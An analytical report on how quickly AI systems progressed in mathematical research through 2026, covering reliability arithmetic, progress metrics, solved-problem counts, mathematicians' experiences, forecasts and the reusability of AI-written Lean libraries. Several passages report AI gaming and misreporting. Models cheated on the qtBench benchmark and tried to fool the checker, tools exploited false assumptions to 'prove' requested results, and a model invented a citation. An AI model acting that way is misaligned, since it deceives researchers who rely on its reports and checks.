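A model that gets each step right 97% of the time will usually fail to complete a 100-step proof, while one that gets each step right 99.9% of the time will usually succeed. Someone who checked a few steps at a time would barely notice the difference. If the error rate per step started at 4% and halved every four months, the chance of completing such a proof would rise from 2% to 13%, 37% and then 61% within a year. The four-month figure is invented, but any steady rate of halving gives a curve of the same shape.

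The table also shows when money can make up for a weaker model. If Lean can identify the correct proof, a model with 97% reliability per step needs about 21 attempts on average to complete 100 steps, and one with 99% reliability needs about three. The weaker model costs more but can still complete the proof, which fits Brown's description. For 500 steps, the weaker model needs about four million attempts on average and the stronger one about 150. An older model's success with a short proof is therefore little reason to think that it could have found a very long one.

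Real proofs don't follow this arithmetic exactly, because models can check and repair their work. A model that makes a mistake in 3% of steps but catches and fixes two thirds of them is 99% reliable per step, and fixing 29 out of 30 would make it 99.9% reliable. A better checking program can therefore produce the same leap as a better model. A proof can also have more than one route, so a failed step doesn't always make the proof fail.

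Steps also depend on one another and differ in difficulty. A false assumption near the start can invalidate everything that follows, and in some proofs nearly all the difficulty lies in one idea. Suppose a model gets each of 99 routine steps right 99.99% of the time but has a 5% chance of finding the key idea. Its overall chance of success is about 5%, as in the table, but perfecting the routine steps would hardly change it. Progress would depend on how quickly the model got better at finding the key idea, which nobody can estimate from its error rate on routine steps.

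GPT-6 Astra failed repeatedly on most of the Erdős conjectures, which suggests that more attempts do not always help. The proofs of these conjectures may be much longer, or they may need an idea that the model never produces, in which case no number of attempts would succeed.

### The earlier debate about metrics

Researchers had a similar argument about language models several years earlier. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, by Jason Wei and colleagues (2022), collected tasks that small models could hardly do and larger ones could suddenly do well. A year later, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of the jumps came from all-or-nothing scoring. When they gave GPT-3 models partial credit for nearly correct arithmetic answers, scores improved gradually instead of suddenly.

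In 2024, Zhengxiao Du and colleagues compared models by how well they predicted text instead of by size. On some tasks, performance stayed near chance until the models' text prediction passed a certain level, even when the score gave partial credit. The choice of metric therefore explained some of the jumps but probably not all.

All-or-nothing scoring reflects how proofs work. An argument with 97 correct steps and three wrong ones does not establish its conclusion, even if the number of correct steps has risen smoothly. Mathematicians could have noticed the change earlier from partial scores, but a complete proof would still have been worth far more than an almost complete one.

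Some mathematical records, such as the exponent of matrix multiplication, can improve by any amount, so they don't have this problem. If the exponent is 2.5, the work needed to multiply two large *n* × *n* tables grows roughly like *n* to the power 2.5. METR reports that the best proven exponent fell from 2.8074 in 1969 to 2.3755 in 1990. After 2010, six improvements reduced it by a total of 0.0024, to 2.371339 in 2024. In August 2026, METR saw no sign of acceleration. OpenAI's October release lowered the exponent to 2.25, according to thezvi, a reduction about 50 times the total from those six improvements.

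Partial credit cannot smooth out that jump. But a single idea can lower the exponent a lot, so even this kind of record can jump when the underlying ability has grown gradually.

### Human time as a yardstick

In March 2025, METR proposed measuring AI systems by the length of the tasks they can do, where length is the time skilled people need for the same work. It fits a curve to a model's successes and failures and finds the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. On a set of mostly software tasks, this "time horizon" had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

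Steady doubling in the length of proof a model can complete can produce a sudden rise in its score on a particular exam. A model with 97% reliability per step has an even chance of completing a proof of about 23 steps. At 99% the figure is 69 steps, and at 99.9% it is 693. Each time the error rate halves, the length roughly doubles. Scores on a test made up entirely of 100-step proofs would therefore improve little for a long time, then rise rapidly, then level off near the maximum.

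In July 2025, METR extended the method to other subjects, including competition mathematics, where people's solving times are fairly easy to estimate. Research mathematics does not appear to have an established time horizon. An open problem has no human solving time yet, so we can only record how long people have tried and failed to solve it. Some First Proof contributors did estimate their own solving times, but these estimates predicted AI's success poorly.

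Another common way to date the change is to list milestones. Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* starts with a test of grade-school problems that OpenAI gave a model about five years ago. The model scored 55%, and children aged nine to 12 scored 60%. In 2023, OpenAI's best model did well on that test and scored 700 out of 800 on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam.

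djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, continues the sequence. The post, from 2 December, moves from models that could not reliably multiply numbers to gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad in mid-2025, then to dozens of open problems in the preceding few months and the Riemann hypothesis in November. It describes frontier AI systems as recently superhuman at finding solutions to open problems.

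The order of these milestones is informative, but there is no common unit for comparing the steps between them. Nobody can say whether the step from the SAT to the Olympiad is larger than the one from the Olympiad to the Riemann hypothesis, so the sequence alone cannot show whether progress sped up. The amount of human help also varies between tasks. djbinder counts problems solved by AI together with those that people solved with heavy AI assistance, so a rise in the count could come from better models or from more mathematicians learning to use them. Nobody can test whether AI is "superhuman" without also specifying a success rate and a cost.

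### Counting solved problems

Counting solved problems over time requires less interpretation than judging milestones, if the list of problems is fixed in advance. In August, METR checked several such lists and found only three problems that AI had helped solve in 2026, which it called weak evidence of acceleration.

Its best example was a list of 100 open problems compiled by the mathematician Ben Green. METR divides them into 101 entries, 13 of which have dated solutions from 2019 to 2025, or just under two a year. In the first seven and a half months of 2026, people and AI systems solved two more and half of a third. Even if the half counts as a full solution, the old rate would produce three or more solutions in a period that long about one time in nine. On a list of 78 problems in computational geometry, METR found no AI solutions.

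The evidence became much stronger in the autumn. One Millennium problem was solved in the list's first 26 years, then two more in less than three months. Christina Pagel's count of famous problems also jumped. These counts show that discovery sped up, but not how much of the increase came from better models rather than higher spending.

For less famous problems, solution dates are unreliable. METR dated solutions to Erdős problems by the year of the paper cited in Thomas Bloom's database, although Bloom warns against this. The resulting series rises in 2024, before AI had solved many of the problems, and METR has no good explanation for the rise. New preprints are easier to date. The monthly number of new combinatorics preprints rose from 377 in January 2026 to 743 in July, but METR does not treat it as a count of discoveries.

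Raw totals can grow even faster than the number of papers. Left to Solve, a website that an 18-year-old student in France built in three nights, invited people to point their AI agents at open problems. It launched on 26 November and reported 2,616 solutions within days, according to Tom's Guide's *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems in a weekend*. Many of the solutions concern integer sequences that few people had studied. Lean checks the proofs, but some proofs answer misstated questions, and the site lists these separately. A count like this is better evidence of how many people joined in than of when the models became able to solve such problems.

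Extrapolating from a burst of results is even riskier. In August the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki predicted that about 99% of current mathematical questions would have solutions by the end of 2026, which METR quotes as an extreme view. On 29 October, 51 of the 68 conjectures on Bloom's list were still open, and people and AI systems would have to solve all of them by the end of December to match the prediction.

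## What mathematicians report from their own work, and what they expect

Most ordinary research goes into questions that are not on any list, so counts of solved problems measure little of it. Mathematicians' accounts of their own projects cover more, because they describe which tasks the mathematicians gave to AI and how much they had to redo. Few of these accounts record every failure, and the mathematicians usually judged the results themselves.

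### A number theory project in Lean

The most detailed account comes from a project on estimates about prime numbers, which Terence Tao launched in 2025 with IPAM, a mathematics institute at his university. Many theorems in this area hold only for "sufficiently large" numbers, without specifying how large. For example, Vinogradov's theorem states that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes. To prove this for every odd number above 5, Harald Helfgott needed estimates with actual numbers in them and computer checks of the smaller cases.

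A typical estimate bounds the difference between *x* and the sum of the natural logarithms of all the primes up to *x*. By a 2022 theorem, this difference is less than 0.00006% of *x* once *x* passes about 11 trillion. Papers in this area use one another's numbers, so one arithmetic error can invalidate many later results. Tao (2026), in *The integrated explicit analytic number theory network*, describes the goal as a "living spreadsheet" in Lean, where someone who improved one estimate could update all the estimates that depend on it within hours or days.

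Early in 2026, AI systems still needed a lot of help with writing formal proofs. In the discussion under Tao's *Personal log* (2026), the mathematician Alex Kontorovich described finishing a formal proof of about 700 lines in February. He had set Claude and GPT against each other, but neither made progress until he worked through the proof himself. He estimated that he, Claude and GPT had each written a third of it.

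By June, the models rarely needed such help. According to *When Terence Tao Says AI Crossed the Critical Threshold of Math Formalization*, Tao posted on 21 June that AI had recently been taking only hours to complete almost every formalization task he issued. Volunteers who knew both number theory and Lean had previously taken weeks to claim and finish such tasks. The AI proofs were hundreds of lines longer than human ones, and reading and organising them had become the bottleneck.

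That same week, an announcement on 26 June changed another specialist's view of what was possible. The link blog skybrian-links quotes the mathematician, who ran a summer school in 2025 on formalizing class field theory, a large body of number theory whose main results take more than 100 pages to prove. At the time, formalizing the whole theory seemed "like a fantasy".

The drop from weeks to hours overstates the labour saved, because the weeks include the wait for a volunteer to claim a task. That wait varied. In January, Tao had thanked contributors in *Explicit estimates, outstanding tasks v2* (2026) for "an immense amount of progress in just over 24 hours".

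The organisers also chose work that suits AI. IPAM's *Integrated Explicit Analytic Number Theory network* describes the calculations as extremely tedious and unlikely to give the people who do them any useful insight. The AI systems mostly had to translate published arguments, so their success is evidence about formalization but little evidence about discovery. The project's sponsor, Math Inc., also develops AI for formalization.

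Even so, delegating tedious work can save a lot of time. According to the article on Tao's post, numerical checking of this kind takes up over two-thirds of his thinking time in number theory. If AI did all of it and he never had to read the output, he could work roughly three times as fast, though any time he spent reading would reduce the gain.

Lean checks every proof, but someone still has to read part of the output. To save time, the project states many published theorems in Lean without proving them, and contributors have sometimes mistranslated a theorem into a false statement. Anything can be proved from a false assumption. For example, if a file assumes that 0 = 1, multiplying both sides by any number shows that the number equals zero. Tao found that AI tools often used such mistakes to "prove" whatever he had asked for.

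People usually noticed a mistranslation at once because the proof was suspiciously easy. In a few cases they noticed only after later, difficult results became easy to prove too. The tools were also good at finding mistranslations that had simple counterexamples, but they missed some when they checked the whole project.

In May, The Decoder's *Terence Tao argues AI could bring division of labor to math* quoted Tao's rule of thumb that the amount of automation one can usefully apply is roughly proportional to how strict the checking is. Lean checks proofs strictly enough for this project to use AI heavily, as long as people read the statements Lean takes on trust. Most mathematicians write their proofs in ordinary language, without such a check.

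### Trials on mathematicians' own problems

In one of the first widely discussed trials of a public model on research problems, Timothy Gowers gave ChatGPT 5.5 Pro some open problems in number theory, and it significantly improved a known bound. In *A recent experience with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro* (2026), Gowers called the result PhD-level research, produced in an hour or so with no serious mathematical input from him. He thought it would make "a perfectly reasonable chapter in a combinatorics PhD" (quoted in Logic Matters' *On the mathematical abilities of LLMs*, 2026). One of the junior researchers involved called the key idea "completely original", according to The Decoder's *Fields Medalist says ChatGPT 5.5 Pro delivered "PhD-level" math research*.

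Gowers chose the problems and judged the answer, and one success isn't enough to estimate a success rate. But the same model passed five of the ten First Proof problems a few weeks later, so his result was probably not a fluke. A mathematician who repeated his trial with a different problem might still have got nothing.

People do not always need expertise to solve an open problem with AI. Nature reported that Liam Price, an amateur with no formal training in mathematics, used ChatGPT to solve Erdős problem 1196, a 1968 conjecture about sets of whole numbers in which no number divides another. According to AI Beat's *The Wrong First Move*, Price gave the problem to GPT-5.4 Pro in a single prompt, and the model used a tool that number theorists had known for 90 years but had never applied to this problem. In October, in *Math 2.0* (2026), Tao told an audience at Caltech that people could increasingly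 often solve open problems with AI without any special expertise.

An expert still has to assess what these users find. In a post after the release of GPT-5.5, Tao reported that nearly twenty claimed full or partial solutions were awaiting assessment on the Erdős problems website, up from at most one or two at a time before then.

Michael Kearns and Aaron Roth of the University of Pennsylvania give the most specific estimate of how often AI proofs are wrong, in an article that the University of Washington republished. In the summer of 2025 they used AI agents to write a 50-page paper in three weeks, which they think would normally have taken months. The paper concerns a network of learning programs that share a dataset but each see only some of its features. Kearns and Roth already knew roughly how the proofs should go, so they described each argument in a few sentences, and the AI turned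 each description into a precise theorem and proof. It also proved a lemma they hadn't asked for, which simplified one of their main arguments.

In March 2026, Kearns and Roth estimated that "perhaps only three-quarters" of proofs were correct. Their estimate is an impression from experience and describes older tools. If it was right, they had to check about 1.3 proofs for each correct one. Aletheia's answers to Erdős problems took about 16 checks each, but Aletheia had to find its arguments alone. The number of checks depends heavily on how much of the argument the mathematician supplies.

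An error rate of 25% is far too high for anyone to skip the checks. In Lijo's worked example, skipping them makes sense only if fewer than 0.85% of the answers are wrong. If a paper relied on ten such proofs and the errors were independent, all ten would be correct only 6% of the time. Undetected errors often led to a dead end, but an expert who found an error could usually get the AI to repair it, so a wrong proof was often worth keeping.

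The tools were also unreliable in ways that have little to do with mathematics. One agent kept proposing to return to a subproject after Kearns and Roth had told it that the work was finished. It could write large amounts of complex code quickly, then struggle for hours to print the number of times a loop had run.

Many mathematicians delegated less than this. A reporter spoke to more than 20 of them at the July congress for Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*. The use they mentioned most often was learning techniques from unfamiliar fields. Alonso Castillo-Ramirez had asked ChatGPT for a cellular automaton (a grid of cells that change by simple rules) with certain special properties. It found one, which became a small part of a larger project.

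The heaviest user in the group, the graduate student Vasiliy Neckrasov, paid $200 a month for OpenAI's Codex. He used it to search the literature, fill gaps in proofs and review drafts, but chose the project and methods himself. He said he wanted AI to help him process his own ideas faster, "rather than replace my own ideas".

By November, some researchers were delegating the ideas to AI too. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a paper on minimum spanning trees on 23 November. A minimum spanning tree is the cheapest set of links that connects every point in a network, such as cables joining a group of towns. The paper gives a method that uses no randomness and runs in time proportional to the size of the network. Whether such a method exists had been an open question for decades.

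Khanna, Putterman and Song wrote that the main ideas in their work were "entirely generated by AI", using GPT-6.2 Astra, with minimal intellectual intervention from people. They described their part as verifying, simplifying and clarifying the work. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson quoted the statement in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026) and wrote that such use of AI had become standard.

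The statement is credible because researchers normally gain by claiming ideas as their own. The paper is therefore good evidence that people outside the AI companies can delegate the hardest part of a major result to AI. Three experts still supplied the question, which was already well known, and had to check and rewrite the proof.

### Disclosures and submissions

Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (2026) reports that by late November, about half of new mathematics papers disclosed AI contributions. This share indicates how widely mathematicians use AI, but it is a poor measure of how much of the mathematics comes from AI, because a paper whose author used a chatbot to find references can count the same as one whose main idea came from a model.

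Some authors also use AI without disclosing it. When contributors to Tao's number theory project discussed a disclosure rule in January, Tao warned in *Disclosure of AI tools in PRs* (2026) that it would be "all too easy to forget". Other authors may prefer not to admit using AI. The true share of papers with some AI help is therefore probably above half, though AI could have done essential work in far fewer than half.

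The share of papers written with AI can also differ from the share of mathematicians who use it. If one mathematician in five used AI, and each of them wrote four times as many papers as a colleague who didn't, their papers would make up half the total.

Submissions to STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, suggest that researchers are producing more papers. The public list for the 2027 conference showed 1,665 submissions in November 2026, up from about 800 for each of the two previous conferences. The number rose despite new rules that limit each author to five submissions and make every submission public under its authors' names.

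More submissions don't necessarily mean more good research. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), the programme committee wrote that AI had made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them, so each submission must include a video in which an author explains the work. Some of the increase may also come from people who submitted early because they feared that someone else's AI would solve their problem first.

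The extra papers add to reviewers' work. If three reviewers each spent five hours on every paper, 800 submissions would take 12,000 hours and 1,665 would take about 25,000. Reviewers may use AI, which could reduce the time needed. But if AI makes papers faster to write than to review, the queue will keep growing, as it did on the Erdős problems website.

Paper counts have also become a poorer guide to a researcher's ability. Lance Fortnow's *How Will We Judge?* (November 2026) reports a proposal by a group of theory faculty that hiring committees consider at most three works a candidate has produced since July 2026, alongside any earlier ones, and test how well the candidate understands them. The July cutoff suggests that these faculty date the change to mid-2026, as Tao's report on formalization does.

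### What early-career mathematicians expect

MIT researchers Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff surveyed graduate students and postdocs for *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (October 2026). They received answers from 268 people at nearly 60 institutions. About 70% said that their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months.

If the 268 were a random sample, the true figure would be within about 5.5 percentage points of 70%. But people anxious about AI may be more likely to answer a survey about it, and a larger sample wouldn't correct for that. The figure also doesn't measure how far people thought their chances had fallen, so a drop from 90% to 85% counts the same as a drop from 60% to 10%.

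Nearly everyone answered before 6 October, when OpenAI released its 722 papers, so the survey may understate current concern. In the previous couple of months, OpenAI had already produced its ten August results and solved the Navier–Stokes problem. Two days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, Ken Ono, a mathematician who had left academia for the start-up Axiom Math, told about 150 people at Berkeley that they might be "graduating into a profession that might not even exist". The audience was angry and frustrated, according to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026).

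The survey is good evidence that AI has changed how young mathematicians see their careers, but weak evidence about what AI can do, because job prospects also depend on funding, hiring and how universities react to AI. A department might stop hiring because its managers believe AI can replace mathematicians, whether or not they are right.

AI can also harm careers without replacing anyone. Tao told Bumiller, in *Why one of the world's greatest mathematicians is on a 'war footing'*, that young mathematicians may lose years of work in the rush to solve problems. A PhD student whose thesis problem is solved in a batch of AI papers can no longer be the first to solve it, however well they understand the subject. Vamsi Pritham Pingali of the Indian Institute of Science told The Indian Express that OpenAI's model had "solved entire research programmes" and left young researchers little time to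 adapt.

### Positions that did not last long

Senior mathematicians have disagreed about what AI will leave for people to do, and the dates of their statements matter because the evidence changed quickly. Yu Deng, who won a Fields Medal in July, predicted that month that AI would help mathematicians instead of replacing them. He expected people to develop new theories and ideas while AI worked out some of the technical details. He said mathematicians would redefine what counted as technical as AI got stronger.

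Deng's view has a precedent in Jordan Ellenberg's 2014 claim that mathematicians had stayed ahead of computers by reclassifying each automated task as "computation". But by November, the division of labour Deng described no longer held in at least one prominent case, when Khanna, Putterman and Song credited AI with the main ideas and did the checking and clarifying themselves. One could defend Deng's prediction by calling those ideas technical details, but then almost nothing could prove it wrong.

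Jacob Tsimerman, another of July's medallists, told Understanding AI that AI would "very shortly" become "robustly superhuman" at what professional mathematicians currently do. He was about to join OpenAI's safety team, according to Understanding AI, or Google DeepMind, according to other coverage of the congress.

Several mathematicians at the congress expected AI to remain poor at building theories. Tsimerman replied that sceptics had first said AI could talk but not do mathematics, then that it could do contest mathematics but not research, and had been wrong each time. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI thought the evidence so far fitted both a future in which AI learns to produce fundamentally new ideas and one in which it reaches a limit.

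In his October lecture, Tao gives a reason why theory building might be different. He attributes AI's rapid progress on proofs to three features: a computer can check them, they need no physical experiments, and there is plenty of good data to learn from. AI does much worse on tasks where success is subjective. No program can check whether a definition is fruitful, so AI companies cannot train a model on definitions as easily as on proofs. This would slow progress but not necessarily stop it, because a definition's usefulness eventually shows up in the theorems that people prove with it.

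In the same lecture, Tao said that most problems at the frontier remained unsolved even with massive computing. Within eight weeks, AI had helped solve several of the most famous ones, including the Riemann hypothesis. His statement is probably still true of most frontier problems, but it gave his audience little warning of these results.

Pavel Etingof and Slava Gerovitch of MIT write in *Mathematics of the Future* (2026) that AI can now produce a decent and sometimes excellent result within an hour, with little or no human help. They add that looking only at successes leaves out the failed attempts, the computing and the human guidance. They published this on 5 October, and in its release the next day OpenAI reported a time of the same order, about three hours of ChatGPT Pro per result.

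They expect society to need mathematicians to set and rank questions even if human help with proofs stops mattering, but they concede that AI may eventually do this better too. Their remaining argument is that mathematics exists partly to expand human understanding, which requires people to take part. That could justify paying mathematicians indefinitely, but it doesn't imply that research by AI would stop without them.

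Daniel Litt makes a similar argument by imagining a library that contains a proof of every theorem and has guides who can find and explain any proof. He writes that a mathematician there would be thrilled, would immediately start asking questions, and would keep working until the answers made sense. In this example, people still have something they want to do after AI has finished the proving. The mathematician still chooses the questions, but only out of curiosity, and nothing in the example prevents the guides from choosing questions too.

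Michael Harris of Columbia University has mostly objected to who speaks for mathematics and who benefits. In June, according to the article on Tao's formalization post, he criticised Tao for publicly endorsing OpenAI and objected to the same person always speaking for the field. In July, he and Rodrigo Ochigame pointed Understanding AI's reporter to a White House report that used AI in mathematics as a case study while arguing for moving resources away from "legacy" research institutions. After the congress, he wrote in his newsletter post *Mathematics is not rational really* that the Leiden Declaration, a statement of the values its signatories want mathematics to preserve, was "something of a consensus".

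Harris's position does not depend on AI being weak, so later results did not make it outdated, as they did some of the others. Stronger AI could make his concern about funding more urgent, because officials could more easily argue that universities no longer need mathematicians.

### How the forecasts fared

Tao's assessments changed quickly. In September 2024 he compared an OpenAI model to "a mediocre, but not completely incompetent, graduate student". *Terence Tao* (Nicholson, 2026), an article on OpenAI's website, reports that by March 2026 he considered AI ready for regular use in mathematics and theoretical physics because it "saves more time than it wastes". In an interview with Patel that month (*Terence Tao*), he forecast that teams of people and AI would dominate mathematics for a lot longer.

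In 2023, according to AI Beat, Tao predicted that the AI of 2026 would be a trustworthy co-author in mathematical research. That forecast has held up fairly well. AI has contributed ideas as a co-author would, and has sometimes supplied all the main ideas in a paper, which few human co-authors do. It is less clearly trustworthy. In the First Proof test in June, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro invented a theorem and attributed it to a real paper. Researchers can trust an AI co-author's formal proof once they have checked the statement, but they still have to check its ordinary writing line by line.

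His most accurate forecast came at the July congress, where he said mathematicians were very close to having a major result that a computer had verified but nobody could understand or explain. Four months later, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis fitted that description.

Other forecasts were wrong in both directions. Superforecasters gave only a 10% chance that another Millennium Prize Problem would be solved by the end of the year, but the proof of the Riemann hypothesis came weeks before then. Bartosz Naskręcki predicted that 99% of current questions would be solved by the same date, which looks far too high. Expertise in mathematics evidently doesn't make someone good at predicting the speed of AI, so a well-documented trial by an unknown mathematician deserves more weight than a confident forecast from a famous one.

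Litt's bet with Tamay Besiroglu on *Annals*-quality papers in number theory is more useful than most forecasts because it defines a threshold. In March 2025, the odds of 3 to 1 were fair if AI had a 25% chance of succeeding. Eleven months later, before AI had solved any of the year's most famous problems, Litt expected to lose.

The bet rules out detailed mathematical guidance, and none of the 2026 results clearly settles it. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is in number theory and is important enough for any journal, but Levent Alpöge chose the approach, and Anthropic has not published the cost. OpenAI's October paper on the zeta function is also in number theory, but it was one of the exceptions to the single-prompt method, and people edited it.

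The bet's limit of $100,000 per paper looks achievable. In FrontierMath Erdős, GPT-6 Astra's attempts cost about $44,000 per solution, including the failures. Solutions to those conjectures would merit a paper in a high-level journal, but few journals are as selective as the *Annals*, and several of the five solutions are in combinatorics.

The bet also requires a paper, which takes more than a correct proof. In First Proof's October round, most of GPT-6 Astra's solutions lacked adequate citations. A system could therefore prove theorems worthy of the *Annals* for some time before it could write papers that the journal would accept.

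## Whether AI can choose the next question and build on its own results

In almost every success so far, a person chose the problem. Delegating research to AI can sustain itself only if the results also raise enough worthwhile new questions (*k*) and are usable enough to build on (*u*). There is much less evidence about *k* and *u* than about *p*, the chance of solving a given problem. AI systems have found good rules when people told them what to explain, and at least one famous AI proof led to a further result within days, but people still chose most of the questions.

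### Finding a rule that explains the data

The answer to some mathematical questions is itself a conjecture. *AI Discovery in Combinatorics* (Cainelli, Iraci and colleagues, 2026) presents qtBench, a benchmark of 29 open problems of this kind. In each problem, an AI system receives some data and must find a simple rule that explains the data exactly. The system doesn't have to prove that the rule always works, because specialists in this field value a natural rule with plenty of numerical support even before it is proved.

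A solved example shows what the task involves. On a 3 × 3 grid, five paths lead from the bottom left corner to the top right by steps up or to the right without dropping below the diagonal. A formula from algebra gives the polynomial 1 + 2*q* + *q*² + *q*³, whose coefficients also add up to five. This suggests that some natural rule assigns 0 to one path, 1 to two paths, 2 to one and 3 to one. Counting the whole squares between the path and the diagonal does this for grids of every size. Assigning the numbers 0, 1, 1, 2 and 3 arbitrarily would also fit the polynomial but explain nothing. Mathematicians needed eight years to find the missing rule in a two-variable version of this problem.

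GPT-6 Astra had two hours for each of the 29 problems and solved none. OpenAI's internal models returned proposals for 21, and Cainelli and colleagues consider ten of these genuine solutions, including counterexamples to three conjectures. At least four of the 21 proposals involved some form of cheating, and the researchers had yet to assess a proposal for one decades-old problem. An expert would have to read roughly two proposals for each genuine solution, compared with 16 candidates per correct answer in Aletheia's sweep of Erdős problems. But nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the runs, so the difference between its internal models and GPT-6 Astra could come from a better model or from more computing.

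The ten solutions are good evidence that AI can find a natural rule when a program can test each guess. They don't measure *k*, because the researchers chose every problem by reading the literature and consulting experts. The researchers also posed the "bigger problems" mentioned in the paper's subtitle, which are whether it is ethical to solve a large share of a field's open problems with AI, and how to release, explain and credit the results.

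One part of the study is relevant to choosing questions, which requires some sense of what is natural and what is contrived. The experts Cainelli and colleagues consulted could not give a formal criterion for telling the two apart, but GPT-6 Astra correctly classified all 102 sample answers it was given, half of them legitimate and half disguised cheats. The samples were simple and Astra had written them, so real submissions could be harder to judge. Rejecting a contrived answer is also easier than recognising a question that will matter in ten years.

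The models cheated even though they could tell the difference. In its own attempts, Astra often gave up on problems it judged too hard and tried to fool the checker instead. A system that chose its own research questions could do the same whenever the worthwhile ones were difficult.

The Algorithmic Bridge reports that OpenAI's Noam Brown said in August that Astra wasn't "building new branches of mathematics". The statement is credible because OpenAI would have gained from a bolder claim. But it predates the October release of 722 papers, which may include questions that the model wrote itself.

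### Whether the statement is harder than the proof

In some research, proving a theorem is easier than working out what to prove. Bessis describes a theorem that was straightforward to state and took only a few pages to prove once he had the right definitions. The hard part was sensing that "something like" this theorem should exist and inventing a framework to express it in.

Daniel Litt noticed a related difference in the solutions to the first ten First Proof problems. In an essay that Bessis quotes, he wrote that people often invented useful objects and terms while solving the problems, whereas the models "usually just plow ahead". If this is typical, AI could solve most of the problems people give it and still contribute few new ones.

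However, Bessis's own career suggests that AI could help with definitions too. He later discovered that the invention he was proudest of was essentially equivalent to a construction in a distant field. He thinks a good language model might have spotted the resemblance early and reached the result before him. Inventing a concept can therefore be partly a matter of recognising a pattern from elsewhere, and a model trained on far more mathematics than any person has read should be good at that.

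Solving problems may also lead to new concepts. Bessis quotes the Fields Medallist Peter Scholze, who says that nobody can find the right definitions by pure thought, and that one has to find problems where progress requires a new concept. A system that attempts thousands of problems will run into many of this kind. To benefit from them, it would have to notice when several proofs need the same missing idea, name it, and state it generally enough for other proofs to use.

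In April, Bessis rated machines' ability to turn one-off formal proofs into reusable theory as barely above zero, though he expects them eventually to surpass people at this as well. Others can check this kind of claim because they can inspect every definition an AI system introduces in a formal proof.

### A correct proof that was hard to reuse

In *Sorries Are Not the Hard Part*, Ilin and Nugent (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Code formalize Grothendieck's vanishing theorem. The theorem concerns sheaf cohomology, which measures how far information about small parts of a space fails to fit together across the whole. By this theorem, the cohomology of a broad class of spaces is zero in every degree above the dimension of the space.

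Ilin and Nugent wrote the Lean statement by hand using only Mathlib's definitions, so Claude could not make the theorem trivial by redefining a term. They also gave Claude a textbook proof to follow. After nine days of work, Claude had produced about 5,000 lines that Lean accepted. Ilin and Nugent call this remarkable and say it was impossible a year earlier.

One of the two, an expert in Lean, then reviewed the code as a possible addition to a shared library. Of the 62 definitions Claude had created, only one was done properly. That one adapted Mathlib's existing construction for open sets to closed sets. One of the flawed definitions only named the statement that *n* is less than the dimension of the space. The name was no clearer than the statement, and it could prevent Lean's automatic tools from using that fact. Some theorems were also too narrow. Claude sometimes started to prove that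 *x* = *y* but proved only that if *x* = 0 then *y* = 0, because the next step needed nothing more.

Claude and OpenAI's Codex spent about two weeks working through a checklist made from the reviewer's comments. They made every specific change the reviewer requested in the theorem statements, even when it meant rewriting a lot of code. But apart from a few artificial changes, they failed to find other statements that needed the same treatment, and the definitions did not noticeably improve.

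When asked for a small set of standard facts about cohomology, the agents wrote a file of almost 800 lines, adding a new lemma whenever a later proof needed one. The later files became much cleaner, but a person would have looked for a few general facts that implied the rest. The agents did better with the simpler concept of dimension.

In this project, a person decided what needed rewriting, and AI rewrote it. *R* counts only results that arise without such human help, so a usable result that required a week of expert review doesn't show that *u* is high.

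The study covers one theorem and models from the spring of 2026. The reviewer knew which version of the code came first, and there was no human formalization of the same theorem for comparison. A mathematician's first draft might also have needed a long checklist, but probably not one for 61 of 62 definitions.

### Reuse in large AI-written libraries

AI systems have since written whole libraries of formal mathematics. *Lean Census* (Asher and Pellegrino, 2026) compares four of these libraries with Mathlib and two smaller human-written libraries. It counts a library as human-written if people review every contribution, even if AI drafted some of them.

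The table shows three of their measures. An inline claim is a fact that an author proves inside a longer proof, where no other proof can use it. "Text used once" is the share of a library's text that belongs to definitions and theorems used by exactly one other item. A private item is one that no other file can use.

| Library | Written by | Lines | Inline claims per theorem | Text used once | Private items |
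|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathlib | People | 2.4 million | 0.21 | 31% | 1% |
| CSLib | People | 49,000 | 0.31 | 36% | 4% |
| PhysLib | People | 207,000 | 0.64 | 43% | 3% |
| FormalFrontier | AI | 713,000 | 0.81 | 37% | 17% |
| Tau Ceti | AI | 6.5 million | 0.89 | 42% | 14% |
| CSLib Frontier | AI | 1.8 million | 1.61 | 51% | 19% |
| Atlas | AI | 1.8 million | 3.22 | 61% | 37% |

The AI systems did build on their own results, since many of their theorems depend on earlier ones. But in Atlas and CSLib Frontier, more than half the text supports exactly one later item. The systems divided long arguments into steps, but seldom into parts that several arguments could share. FormalFrontier and Tau Ceti do at least as well as PhysLib on this measure, so low reuse isn't inevitable when AI writes the code.

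Some of the difference may come from the libraries' purposes. Mathlib's community keeps a separate archive of one-off proofs, which people write and review. It has 0.89 inline claims per theorem, the same as Tau Ceti, but only 3.3% of its items are private. Purpose could therefore explain why AI proofs contain so many inline claims, but not why so much of the AI systems' work is unavailable to other files. Mathlib's age matters too, because people have spent years reorganising it.

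None of these measures estimates *u* directly. Mathlib has the largest share of items that nothing else in the library uses, because many of them were written for outside users. Estimating *u* from internal reuse alone would wrongly place Mathlib's results among the least useful.

### What followed the famous results

People did the follow-up work on the best-known AI proofs of the spring. GPT-5.4 Pro solved Erdős problem 1196 in April, and within two days Terence Tao had found a different and simpler proof, according to Microcanonical's *21st Century Mathematics* (2026). Quanta Magazine reports that mathematicians also improved substantially on OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture within weeks. Experts could evidently build on both AI arguments, but they supplied the new ideas themselves, so neither case shows that AI could have continued alone.

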